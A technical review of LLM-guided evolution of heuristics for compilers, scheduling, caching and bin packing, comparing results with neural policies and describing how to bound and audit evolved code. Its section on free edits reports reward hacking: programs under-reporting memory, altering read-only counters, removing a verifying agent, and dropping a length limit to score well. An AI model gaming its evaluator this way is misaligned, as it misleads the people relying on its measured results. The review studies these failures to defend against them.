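A processor works fastest on values in its few registers. LLVM's register allocator takes values from a queue in order of priority and tries to find a register for each. Magellan searched for the priority rule on a large production search workload. The best rule it found gave every value the same priority, so only the order in which values joined the queue mattered. The result was 0.15% slower than LLVM's complicated handwritten rule, compared with 0.55% slower at the start of the search.

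Chen and colleagues count this as matching the handwritten rule. It also indicates that priorities hardly matter for this workload. If so, a neural network would gain little either. Trying a trivial rule is an easy way to find this out before building anything. Google's register allocation network makes a different decision, which LLVM's documentation calls eviction, so the two have not been compared directly.

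### Where the learned policy wins

Learned policies have their clearest advantage in routing. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the Magellan team, compared evolved code with published neural policies on four kinds of problem. In the travelling salesman problem, the program builds a tour by choosing the next stop. In the delivery problem, vehicles also have limited capacity. In job-shop scheduling, the program chooses which operation a factory should start next, with the aim of finishing all jobs as early as possible. In max-cut, it divides the points of a network into two groups to maximize the total weight of the links between them.

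| Problem | Evolved code | Learned policy | Evolved code compared with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of 50 stops (length) | 6.498 | 5.739 | 13% longer |
| Tour of 200 stops (length) | 12.499 | 10.796 | 16% longer |
| Deliveries to 50 customers (length) | 9.650 | 8.180 | 18% longer |
| Deliveries to 200 customers (length) | 25.217 | 20.832 | 21% longer |
| Standard delivery benchmark (length) | 38,099 | 39,121 | 2.6% shorter |
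| Factory, 10 jobs on 10 machines (time) | 913.1 | 976.5 | 6.5% shorter |
| Factory, 20 jobs on 20 machines (time) | 1,812.2 | 1,971.3 | 8.1% shorter |
| Max-cut, 200 points (weight, higher is better) | 189.4 | 184.3 | 2.7% higher |

On routing, the evolved code produced longer tours than the network, even though the network had helped to create it. During the search, the system compared each candidate's choices with the network's and described the disagreements to the language model. Without this help, the evolved code's tours of 50 stops were longer still, averaging 6.612. The network's tours were only 0.5% longer than those of LKH, a conventional routing solver that took about ten times as long to run. The evolved code was also slower than the network, taking 0.28 seconds to the network's 0.10, although the network ran on a graphics processor.

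Each search tried only 100 programs, whereas AlphaEvolve typically draws thousands of samples, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. On the standard delivery benchmark, whose problems differ from those in the search, the evolved code was slightly ahead, but its lead was only about as large as the variation between its runs. FM Logistic's warehouse also involves a routing problem, so a network might have saved more there than the evolved code did.

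In the factory problem, the evolved code beat two neural policies, but both were weak. A classical handwritten rule also beat them at 10 jobs and at 20. For 20 jobs, the rule's time was 1,946.2 and the better network's was 1,971.3. The evolved code finished 7% earlier than the rule, which is a real improvement but does not show what a stronger network could achieve. A comparison with a learned policy is only informative if the policy beats the simple rules.

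### Control tasks

Control problems require a sequence of actions in a changing physical system. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested evolved code on LunarLander, a small simulation in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The program receives eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt, and chooses among four actions. The learned policy was a network of about 10,000 weights trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

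The evolved policy has 59 lines and uses different rules at high, middle and low altitude. It succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for the network, where success means earning at least 200 points. But its average reward was only 144, compared with 214 for the network, so its failed episodes must have averaged about 13 points or less. The network's higher average despite fewer successes suggests that many of its failures fell just short of 200 points. Guo and colleagues recommend evolved code for tasks where only success counts, but in a real landing the severity of a failure would matter too.

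The evidence for the higher success rate is also thin. Guo and colleagues scored candidates on ten episodes each during the search. If the final success rates also came from ten episodes, the difference is one landing. The 59-line policy came from an extended search, for which they report no range of variation. The network used default training settings. With a smaller budget of about 45 language-model calls, the same search method averaged 67 points and succeeded 40% of the time.

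Other control studies leave out learned policies. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) evolved programs for hot steel rolling that choose how hard and how fast to press a slab on each pass through the rollers. It does not compare them with neural policies, on the grounds that the policies and their training budgets differ and that its formal checking method does not apply to networks. *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026) evolved rules for a simulated factory with automated vehicles. Its best program beat conventional planning methods on all 100 test runs, but none of those methods was a neural policy. Both studies show that evolved code can improve on handwritten rules, but they leave open whether it can replace a network.

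### Estimating the answer for a new problem

The number of inputs that affect the right decision gives a useful first estimate of whether a heuristic can match a learned policy. Google's Borg heuristic uses four numbers, and the lunar lander uses eight. Magellan's inliner for small programs uses a few kinds of fact, such as instruction counts, the number of callers and constant arguments. A person or a language model can write down how to trade off a handful of inputs. But in a tour of 50 stops, the best next stop can depend on the arrangement of all the stops, which takes 100 coordinates to describe. A short scoring function loses information because it has to summarise that arrangement in a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest stops.

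More inputs can also improve an evolved heuristic. Magellan's gain rose from 4.27% to 5.23% when the search could use more than the prepared facts. If an evolved heuristic performs worse than a network, an engineer should therefore compare their inputs before concluding that the problem needs a network.

Evolved code has an advantage over a learned policy when evaluation is slow but trustworthy. Chen and colleagues reported in their talk that a few hundred samples are enough to approach the best known results, even when each sample means rebuilding and measuring a whole program. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more trials, so engineers may have to train on a faster substitute. The inlining network, for example, was trained on the size of separately compiled pieces. The advantage largely disappears when the simulator is fast. On LunarLander, the extended code search used roughly a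 million simulator steps, about as many as PPO.

A fast evaluator also lets engineers repeat the search. Siboni and colleagues could simulate the rolling of a slab in well under a second, and ran 52 searches of up to 30 iterations. The best heuristic scored 55.5 and a simple handwritten one scored 41.0, but the median search reached only 30.4. Some of the searches were very short, and only one found the best heuristic. An engineer who ran a single search might easily have concluded that evolved code could not match the handwritten rule.

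The last consideration is whether the decision relies on patterns that only a large model can represent. For example, the patterns useful for predicting how long a job will run may be spread over thousands of combinations of user, program and time of day. Evolved code can still use a learned model's prediction as an input.

If these considerations do not settle the matter, engineers can train a network only for comparison. They should give it the same inputs and objective as the code, and test both on data that neither has used. If the network is better by only a few tenths of a percentage point, engineers may reasonably prefer code they can read and edit. But tours that are 13% longer would probably cost a delivery company more than running a network. The network's feedback can also improve the code, as it did for Chen, Qin and colleagues. In their factory problem with 20 jobs, removing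 that feedback made the evolved schedules about 2% longer, even though the evolved code already beat the network.

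## Limiting what the heuristic may decide

Evolved code that matches a neural network's average performance can still contain mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than poor packing. A faulty program could put a job on a machine without room for it, corrupt the scheduler's memory or never finish. Engineers can rule out most of these accidents by limiting what the evolved code may do. The evolved code only scores each option, while trusted code, written and reviewed in the usual way, finds the permitted options, keeps the records and carries out the decision.

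Suppose a job needs 4 units and three machines have 5, 3 and 8 units free. The trusted code's legality check first removes the machine with 3 units, and then the code calls the scoring function for the other two. A faulty function may score the worse of those two higher, but it cannot send the job to the machine that lacks room. Borg filters machines this way before its evolved function ranks them.

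The same limits work for a learned policy. A network that returns one number per machine cannot pick the machine with 3 units either, and LLVM applies the same legality check whether a network or Magellan's code makes the inlining decision. This kind of safety comes from the interface, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the code.

### Free edits to a cache simulator

In *VULCAN*, a paper for the EuroSys conference on computer systems, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) tested what happens without the boundary. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write complete cache replacement (eviction) policies for the libCacheSim simulator. They scored the programs on ten recorded storage workloads and compared them with FIFO, which removes whichever item entered first.

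In the first test, an evolutionary search ran for fifty rounds. A policy in libCacheSim has to report how many bytes of bookkeeping it keeps per item, because the simulator uses that figure to decide whether a new item fits. Several programs, including the best one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40, which would hide up to 24 megabytes in a cache of a million items. The simulator therefore admitted more items than the cache could hold, and the hit rate rose. The programs had to be corrected by hand before the real gain could be measured.

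In the second test, a coding agent that could read the simulator's code and run tools wrote ten policies. None repeated the bookkeeping trick, but four changed counters that policies may only read. The second-best policy also contained a double free, an error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice and may then crash or corrupt other data. The error was in the function that deletes an item by name, and the tests missed it because they only called the function that picks an item and evicts it.

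| Design | What the language model wrote | Faults | Fewer misses than FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, free edits | Whole policy | Bookkeeping under-reported | 1.2 to 13.66%, after manual fixes |
| Coding agent, free edits | Whole policy | Read-only counters changed in four of ten, one double free | 0.2 to 23% |
| Choice among eight items picked by LRU | One function | No safety violations | 0.05 to 7.76% |
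| Plain LRU | Nothing | | 0.04 to 7.53% |

The gains in the first two rows are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 3 to 5.1% for the search and 36.4 to 46.8% for the agent and does not explain the difference.

According to Dwivedula and colleagues, a Berkeley project on AI-driven systems research found similar faults, including programs that used an item after deleting it or followed an invalid pointer. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the project's first paper, classifies its failures with the help of a language model that judged 420 search records. About a third were programs that did not compile or ran out of resources, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were programs that ran but ignored a constraint, fitted only the test data or exploited a loophole. This last group matters most for production, because programs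 that do not compile are never deployed.

In two of the Berkeley cases, the search got around a rule that it could trade away or delete. In the first, the evaluator scored a cache algorithm for graphics processors on both correctness and speed. The final program was faster but still failed some edge-case tests. In the second, the search modified a team of language-model agents that write software, and the evaluator penalised every failure it found in their work, including failures of verification. Once the search could change which agents were in the team, it removed the verifying agent. The team then completed 30% of its programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best earlier variant. Cheng and colleagues concluded that engineers must choose carefully which parts of the code a search may change.

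A correctness test during the search can catch errors, but only those it triggers. A follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared three open-source search tools. ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that pass its correctness check, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, has no such check. The double free would have passed such a check because no test reached it.

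Even a small interface can let a heuristic decide too much. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for rules for choosing which parts of a long prompt a language model keeps in memory. The evolved code had two functions, one to score the parts and one to select those to keep. In one candidate, an edit deleted the few characters that cut the list to its permitted length. The program then kept everything, so it lost no information and scored artificially well. Poudel and colleagues then tightened the evaluator's checks on what the selection function returns.

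This error could not have happened if trusted code had made the selection. The paper's measurements suggest that the search would have lost little, because changing the scoring function gained 67.2 points on the benchmark, while changing the selection rule made a difference of about 0.1.

In *CACHEFORGE*, Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and let the language model rewrite a processor cache's whole replacement policy, hoping to find new kinds of algorithm. Without guidance, the model broke the simulator's interface and wrote policies whose bookkeeping grew without limit. The researchers added automatic checks before simulation and a storage budget. The model supplies its own estimate of each policy's storage. If the budget relies on that estimate, it has the same weakness as the 16 bytes reported to libCacheSim.

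### A boundary drawn too tightly

In the third row of the table, the evolved function had too little freedom. A fixed rule, such as LRU (which evicts the least recently used item), picked eight candidates, and the evolved function could only choose among them. None of the resulting programs broke the simulator or violated memory safety, but the best was nearly indistinguishable from plain LRU. When FIFO picked the candidates, the gain over FIFO was at most 0.19%. The candidates were probably so alike that the choice among them hardly mattered.

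Dwivedula and colleagues modelled this interface on HALP, a learned eviction policy for YouTube's content delivery network. The small gain came from one search of fifty rounds and does not show that a learned policy would do equally badly in the same position.

### Vulcan's interfaces and language

Vulcan lets the evolved code do more than choose among eight items, but gives it no direct access to the surrounding system. Developers write a template in ordinary code that determines when the policy runs, which raw facts it receives and how the system carries out its decision. The language model writes the function that makes the decision, using one of two interfaces. With RANK, the function scores one option at a time, and trusted code sorts the options and takes as many as it needs. This suits cache eviction or choosing the next thread to run on a processor. With VALUE, the function returns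 a single number, such as a processor frequency or the number of copies of a service to run.

Both kinds of function are stateless, meaning they remember nothing between calls. Good heuristics often need history, such as how often an item has been requested lately. Vulcan supplies it through listeners, reusable blocks of trusted code that track a raw fact and maintain statistics about it, including moving averages, percentiles and counts over a recent window. The language model chooses which listeners to attach and uses their values, but it never manages the memory behind them, where many of the errors in the free-edit tests arose.

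The model writes its function in Anvil, a small language that resembles C++ without its dangerous parts. Anvil allows numbers, arithmetic, conditions, built-in mathematical functions and loops with a fixed limit. It has no pointers or arrays, so a program cannot read or write memory it does not own. Programs cannot allocate lasting memory, so they cannot leak any. Anvil has no recursion or unlimited loops, so every call must end. The compiler rejects anything outside these rules and translates the rest into C in under a second, without adding runtime overhead.

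These three properties hold for every program the compiler accepts, whatever the language model writes, which is what "safe by construction" means. The guarantee also requires the listeners to be safe, because Anvil programs call them and they are written in C++. Vulcan's library and the Anvil compiler, about 3,500 lines each, must be correct too, but that work only has to be done once. The template for each new task took 62 to 104 lines, and a single 74-line template served all 32 cache experiments described below.

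### Results in three domains

The first domain was buying cloud computing. Providers sell spare machines, called spot instances, for as little as an eleventh of the normal price, but can take them back at any time. For a job with a deadline, the scheduler repeatedly chooses whether to use a spot instance, pay for a normal machine or wait. A greedy rule uses spot instances whenever it can and switches to a normal machine at the last safe moment. Uniform Progress, the best published rule, keeps the job on an even pace towards its deadline.

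Over 21,600 simulated jobs, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with the greedy rule. An unrestricted search in the style of the Berkeley project saved $4.31, and Uniform Progress saved about $1.45. The paper's headline figure of 4.9 times higher savings compares Vulcan's savings with those of Uniform Progress, not their total bills. Vulcan's code used listeners to measure how scarce spot instances had recently been, and committed to normal machines earlier when spot instances were scarce. Without listeners, it saved about 40% as much.

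Surprisingly, the restricted search beat the unrestricted one. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a smaller search space helps the language model make useful changes, but the result could also be due to chance, since they describe only one search of each kind. In a follow-up, Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve three times on the same scheduling problem with each of two language models. The average costs for the two models were 6% and 11% higher than the best hand-designed policy's.

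The interface was a disadvantage when the scheduler could also move jobs between regions. Vulcan needed a VALUE function to choose an action and a RANK function to choose the destination, so VALUE could not consider how good the available destinations were when choosing whether to move a job. Vulcan still beat a handwritten rule in four of six scenarios, but it saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search.

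Cache eviction was harder. Dwivedula and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 32 combinations of workload, cache size and item sizes, and compared the results with nine existing policies. Vulcan's code beat all nine in two cases and was among the top three in 13. In at least 18 cases it trailed the best policy by more than 5%. The paper's claim that Vulcan cuts misses by up to half comes from a Twitter workload, where Vulcan missed 35.4% of requests and two well-known handwritten policies missed 73.4% and 72.5%. That comparison leaves out the other seven baselines. One of them, a learned policy called LRB, beat Vulcan in six cases but took 27 times as long to run on average. Vulcan's policies took about 13 times as long as LRU.

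The cache experiments used different workloads from the free-edit tests and did not include an unrestricted search, so they do not show whether Vulcan keeps the gains from free edits. Only the cloud scheduling experiments include that comparison.

The third domain was tiered memory, in which a computer has a small amount of fast memory and a larger amount of slow memory. The heuristic ranks pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) to decide which to move to the fast tier. The search used a single benchmark, GUPS, on a machine that imitated slow memory. The resulting heuristic was 14.2% better than ARMS, a recent handwritten system, when running GUPS on real hardware, and equal to it on three other workloads.

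The GUPS heuristic multiplies a page's recent accesses by a bonus that grows when the page is becoming busier. A page with a steady 150 accesses scores 232.5, while a page with 100 accesses that has heated up quickly scores 237.5 and ranks higher. A second heuristic, evolved on a graph-processing program, reached only 96% of ARMS's performance on that program. Dwivedula and colleagues suspect that the program jumps between pages in patterns that a separate score for each page may not capture well. But the GUPS heuristic also scores each page separately, and it matched ARMS on the graph-processing program, so a better heuristic was possible within the RANK interface.

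### What the guarantees leave out

The search for a memory heuristic started from a program that scores every page 0 and therefore never moves any pages. That program is memory-safe, leaks nothing and always finishes. A spot scheduler that always returned "wait" would have the same three properties but miss every deadline.

A program that is guaranteed to finish may also take too long. Anvil allows a loop with a fixed limit of a trillion steps, which would be too slow for cache eviction. In the cache experiments, a 100-second time limit during the search discouraged slow programs, but it tested their speed only on the workloads used in the search.

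Anvil's three guarantees also don't prevent division by zero. The paper prints a simplified extract of one evolved cache policy that divides an item's number of requests by the time between its arrival and its latest request. That time is zero for an item that nobody has requested since it arrived, though the full 50-line program may handle this case. Once Anvil has been translated into C, dividing a whole number by zero usually stops the program. Dividing decimals by zero can produce infinity or "not a number", a value that is neither larger nor smaller than any other number and can disrupt the sorting of scores in the trusted code. The paper describes no check on the scores that come back. Google's Borg function has the same weakness when a job requests no CPU, and writing it in Anvil would not remove it. A few lines in the trusted code could replace any invalid score with the lowest possible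 one, and would also work for a network's output.

Trusted code can also limit the consequences of a bad decision. Suppose a job needs 10 more hours of computing, and moving it to a normal machine takes half an hour. If the trusted code forces the move once 10.5 hours remain before the deadline, the job will finish on time however bad the heuristic is, provided a normal machine is available. The rule doesn't guarantee any savings, because the entire job will run at the normal price if the heuristic always waits.

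*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of methods that combine predictions with classical algorithms, warns against mistaking such safeguards for performance proofs. Some algorithms have a proved limit on how much worse than the best possible result they can be, even when the prediction is wrong. Restricting the available actions, monitoring the cost or switching to an older heuristic does not provide such a limit. The survey recommends that evaluations report what signal triggers a fallback, whether the action is reversible, whether the fallback is still feasible at that point and how often the fallback is used.

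A fallback may be worse than the heuristic it replaces. In the spot experiments, Uniform Progress cost more than the simple greedy rule in 52% of cases, even though it was the best published method and an engineer might have chosen it as the safe option for that reason.

### The same limits on a learned policy

A network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications for every decision, so it always finishes. It needs no memory of its own beyond its weights and some working space. If engineers trust the library that runs it, as Vulcan's users trust the listeners, a network behind the RANK interface can have the same three properties as an Anvil program. The deadline rule and the check for invalid scores also work for the network.

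Learned policies can also have proofs about their behaviour. Several of Vulcan's authors had earlier worked on C3, a method for training neural networks to control internet congestion, with formal certificates of their behaviour. Dwivedula and colleagues nonetheless prefer code to neural networks, because the networks are opaque, need their own training and serving systems, and take time to run for every decision. Only the first of these objections concerns readability.

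### Whether people still need to read the code

Dwivedula and colleagues argue that safety checks have to be automatic because manual review becomes impractical when a search produces many heuristics. Cheng and colleagues put more weight on human review, writing that small pieces of generated code are easier to interpret, which helps to verify them, and that they readily understood the evolved programs in all their case studies. Mhapsekar and colleagues also count readable code as an advantage over neural cache policies, whose reasoning users cannot inspect, but their main claim is that their system can change the structure of the algorithm itself.

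Review effort depends more on how many heuristics engineers deploy than on how many a search generates. Mhapsekar and colleagues generated 10,687 policies, but nobody needs to read the discarded ones. The two cache heuristics that the Vulcan paper describes in most detail have 29 and 50 lines. At 50 lines each, all 32 would come to 1,600 lines, which one person could review in a few days. If a company had 1,000 caches and ran a new search for each every month, reviewers would face 50,000 lines a month and would probably stop reading carefully. FunSearch-style code for a single scheduler, as at Google, is easy to review by comparison.

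Dwivedula and colleagues also found the false bookkeeping in the free-edit tests by reading the programs, after the evaluator had rewarded it. That kind of review has to cover memory, the simulator's rules and the quality of the decision. Vulcan's boundary lets the reviewer skip the first two and ask whether the decision makes sense, for example whether a bonus for pages that are heating up would suit a workload with short bursts of activity. A reviewer can judge that by reading a two-line formula, but would have to run experiments to judge it for a network behind the same boundary.

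## Auditing an evolved heuristic before release

Before an evolved heuristic goes live, someone has to judge whether its decisions make sense. Readable code should make that easier, but reading it may not be enough. Herrmann and Pallez audited two of FunSearch's bin-packing programs in detail. They worked out the first mostly by reading it, but to understand the second they had to run experiments like those engineers run on a neural network.

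### What FunSearch's developers claimed

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) and wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". That comparison makes sense in mathematics, where the alternative to a program often is a list of numbers. One of their results was a collection of more than 200,000 vectors that a few lines of code can generate. For an engineer choosing a packing rule, the alternative is best fit, which is shorter and clearer than any program FunSearch produced.

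In one case from mathematics, researchers learned something by reading an evolved program that they could not easily have seen in its output. They were looking for admissible sets, collections of vectors that help mathematicians build large sets of points with no three in a line. They noticed that the program handled twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed that the set it built stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group, and then restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. The first program had raised a long-standing lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

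Several of the evolved bin-packing programs reportedly put an item in the fullest bin only if the fit was very tight, and otherwise chose a bin that would have more space left.

### c12, a program that people can work out by reading

c12 is the best program FunSearch found for bins of 150 units and items with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. The search scored its candidates on 20 practice problems of 120 items each. The program uses only the gap, the space that would remain in a bin after the item is added.

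| Gap | Score | When c12 chooses such a bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 | Whenever one exists |
| 3 | 3 | If no bin scores higher |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | If no bin scores higher |
| 6 or 7 | 1 | If no bin scores higher |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 | Never |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 | Never |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 | Never |
| 16 to 21 (three branches) | 0.98 | Never |
| 22 or more | 0.99 | If no gap is 7 or less |

Suppose an item of 30 arrives and three bins have 35, 45 and 55 units left. The item would leave gaps of 5, 15 and 25, which score 2, 0.97 and 0.99, so c12 picks the first bin. Without the first bin, c12 would pick the third, although the item fits more closely in the second. It would never pick the second bin, even without the other two, because an empty bin would score 0.99, since even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 there.

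The reason is that no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can never take another item, and those 15 units are wasted. The third bin would have 25 units left, enough for an item of 20 to 25. c12 therefore closes a bin only when it wastes 7 units or less. Herrmann and Pallez add that the rule needs a long stream of items to fill the bins it keeps open. In their tests with fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit on average.

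The scores for gaps of 8 to 21 rise slowly from 0.9 to 0.98, but no decision depends on this apparent preference because all of these scores are below 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the program's eleven branches can be removed. Every gap from 8 to 21 then reaches the same remaining branch and scores 0.98.

This deletion is safe only while an empty bin is available, which is always true in textbook bin packing but not in a data centre with a fixed number of machines. If the only bins with room had 38 and 50 units left, an item of 30 would leave a gap of 8 in the first or 20 in the second. The original c12 would choose the bin with 50 units left, and the shortened version would choose whichever came first. A reviewer who deletes a branch should therefore write down the assumption that made the branch useless.

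Herrmann and Pallez then replaced all eleven branches with two thresholds. Their version applies best fit to the bins that would be left with a gap of 7 or less. If there are none, it takes the first bin with a gap of more than 21. On 1,000 test problems of 500 items, this version used as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of cases and differed by one bin in the rest. Both programs used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, or roughly four fewer on a problem that needs about 200. The small differences between the two programs come from ties. For example, c12 gives an exact fit and a gap of 2 the same score, so it takes whichever bin is first in the list.

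### c14, a program that reading did not explain

The program c14 is for bins of 100 units and items drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve on which most sizes here fall between 20 and 65. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that on problems with 5,000 such items, FunSearch's heuristic used 0.68% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.98% for best fit. The gain is therefore larger than c12's, but the code is much harder to understand. It first calculates a number for each bin:

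f(s, b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

s is the item size, b is the bin's free space and c is the bin capacity. For the sizes in question, f almost always falls as b rises, so emptier bins get lower values. The next line reverses the sign for every bin except those the item would fill exactly. An exact fit then has the highest score, and if there is none, the emptiest bin does. If the program ended here, it would open a new bin for nearly every item without an exact fit, wasting a great deal of space.

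The last line prevents this by subtracting the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Nothing in the packing problem suggests why a bin's neighbour should matter. An example calculated from the formula shows the effect for an item of size 50 and three bins, the last of which is empty.

| Order of the bins in the list | Score with 60 free | Score with 80 free | Score with 100 free | Choice |
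|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order, before the last line | −33.5 | −10.6 | −4.1 | New bin |
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | Bin with 80 free |
| 80, 60, 100 | −22.9 | −10.6 | 29.4 | New bin |

The second and third rows have the same item and bins, but c14 makes different choices because the bins are in a different order. A reviewer can calculate each score by hand and still not know what the rule does over thousands of items.

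Herrmann and Pallez therefore turned to experiments. Plots of the formula suggested that a bin scores well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is fairly full, so they compared c14 with worst fit, item by item, on a stream of 50,000 items. When both rules used a partly filled bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not. For those cases, they measured the space that worst fit's choice would have left and found that c14 tends to open a new bin when that space would be less than about 20.

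This let them describe c14 in words. If an item fits a bin exactly, c14 puts it there. Otherwise it uses worst fit, as long as that leaves a gap of more than about 20. If not, it opens a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. The description is approximate, and Herrmann and Pallez note that its differences from c14's actual behaviour are not negligible. In the last row of the table, for instance, the description predicts that the item goes in the bin with 80 free, but c14 opens a new one.

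They concluded that a completely black-box algorithm would have needed the same kind of experimental work, which slightly overstates the case. They still had to run experiments, but they could tell from the code which ones to run. The formula suggested worst fit as the rule to compare with, and the last line shows that the order of the bins matters. Someone testing a black box would discover that only by thinking to shuffle the bins.

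### The EoH heuristic and more recent programs

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, tried to make evolved programs easier to understand by storing a plain-language description with each one and having the language model revise both. After about 2,000 queries, far fewer than FunSearch needed, their system, EoH, produced a heuristic for the same Weibull problem. This heuristic combines an exponential, a square root and a bonus for bins with plenty of free space. Herrmann and Pallez consider it less opaque than c14, because a bin's score depends only on the item and that bin's free space, but still largely hard to explain.

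Algebra helps more here than it does with c14. The exponential part matters only for very tight fits. For other bins, the score is the item's size divided by the free space, times the square root of the gap left after placing the item, plus a constant. For an item of 40, an empty bin scores 3.40, a bin with 70 free scores 3.43 and a bin with 60 free scores 3.28. EoH's function therefore chooses the bin with 70 free over an empty one, but opens a new bin instead of using the one with 60 free. This is c12's strategy with a cut-off that depends on the item's size. The bonus of 0.5 for bins with more than four times the item's size free remains puzzling. It makes the function open a new bin for an item of 20 even when a bin with 40 free is available.

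Newer evolved programs contain more explanation, but it is not always reliable. *Dream-COP* (2026) prints a bin-packing rule by the language model GPT-6-Luna with comments that describe its purpose accurately. The rule rewards exact fits and penalises leftover gaps smaller than 45, a typical item size. It still accepts some of those gaps, which a reviewer could miss. With bins of capacity 100 and an item of size 40, it prefers a bin with 61 free to a new one, but prefers a new one to a bin with 60 free. Its effective cut-off for that item is a gap of about 21, which the comments don't mention.

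One rule in *Ballad* (2026) adds up several weighted terms, and its comments read like notes the language model made while deciding what to write. One term is headed "Item Similarity to Existing Items", but its code ignores the items in the bin and compares the new item with the bin's free space, so it rewards a tight fit. Google's Borg function has variable names that mislead in the same way. *Directing to Diversify* (2026) prints a rule that is described as favouring both tight placements and moderately full bins. These aims conflict because a tight placement leaves a bin full, and a reader has to calculate scores to find out which aim the rule favours.

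### A simpler replacement

Herrmann and Pallez noticed that the evolved programs all follow roughly the same strategy, and wrote it down as a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If any bins would have a gap of at most a, put the item in the fullest of them.
2. Otherwise, apply first fit, best fit or worst fit to the bins that would have a gap of more than b.
3. If there are no such bins, open a new one.

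The three versions are called ab-FirstFit, ab-BestFit and ab-WorstFit. An engineer can explain both numbers, a and b, to a colleague. The number a is the most space worth wasting to finish a bin, and b is the smallest leftover that a later item is likely to fill.

| Problem | Best version | a | b | Fewer bins than the evolved program | Fewer bins than best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins of 150, even sizes from 20 to 100 | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
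| Bins of 100, Weibull sizes | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) | 3.39% |

The value of b for the Weibull problem is close to the cut-off found in the experiments on c14. All the experiments, including the tuning of a and b, took a few minutes on a laptop. Neighbouring values of a and b gave similar results, so the rule doesn't need a perfect pair. The paper doesn't make clear whether a and b were chosen on different problems from those used for the comparison. If they weren't, any advantage from the overlap is probably small, since there are only two numbers to choose, but it might account for part of a lead as narrow as 0.12%. The safe conclusion is that the simple rule performs at least about as well as the evolved programs on the problems they were evolved for. Neither kind of rule can be expected to keep its advantage on other item sizes without new tuning.

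FunSearch can be defended on the grounds that its evolved programs led the researchers to the simpler idea, and Herrmann and Pallez largely accept this. They write that their study seems to support the process FunSearch's developers proposed, in which the system suggests a solution and researchers look for interesting features in it. They also admit it may have helped to know that a rule better than best fit existed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described half of the rule in 2023, when they reported the preference for very tight fits.

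By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on its published heuristics. Later researchers ran new searches instead. Herrmann and Pallez's dispute with FunSearch's developers is mainly about whether these programs count as a mathematical discovery, which matters little to an engineer trying to improve a scheduler. For that engineer, the evolved program was useful as evidence that best fit could be beaten, but the two-number rule is the better one to release.

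### An audit procedure

The same steps work for other evolved heuristics. The first is to remove code that has no effect. A reviewer can delete each branch, term and constant in turn and check whether any decision changes, which is more sensitive than checking the final score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such code is common. In a typical run among the 121 it analysed from four search systems, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs. A line's presence in the final program is therefore weak evidence that the program needs it. EoH prompts the language model to identify and remove redundant parts during the search, but this does not replace testing whether each part has an effect.

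The reviewer should then describe the behaviour in words, without referring to the code. "Close a bin only if the gap is 7 or less, and otherwise leave more than 21" fully describes c12 apart from its ties. Nobody could have written such a sentence for c14 from the code alone, and a reviewer who gets stuck here will need to run experiments.

Language models can draft the description. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses them to do this for scheduling rules evolved by genetic programming. According to the paper, such rules are interpretable in theory but often inaccessible to the people who have to use them, because they grow into large nested formulas. A fluent description may still be wrong, as the comments in *Ballad* were, so it needs to be tested. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes an automatic test in which one language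 model describes a program in words and another tries to rebuild the program from the description. Comparing how the two programs behave shows how much the description left out.

That comparison can be misleading if it counts matching moves. The 2023 paper used programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which many of the moves are workers collecting resources, so two programs with completely different strategies can look alike. The same problem occurs in packing when only one bin has room for an item. Every rule chooses that bin, so even a thousand such cases can't show whether the description is right.

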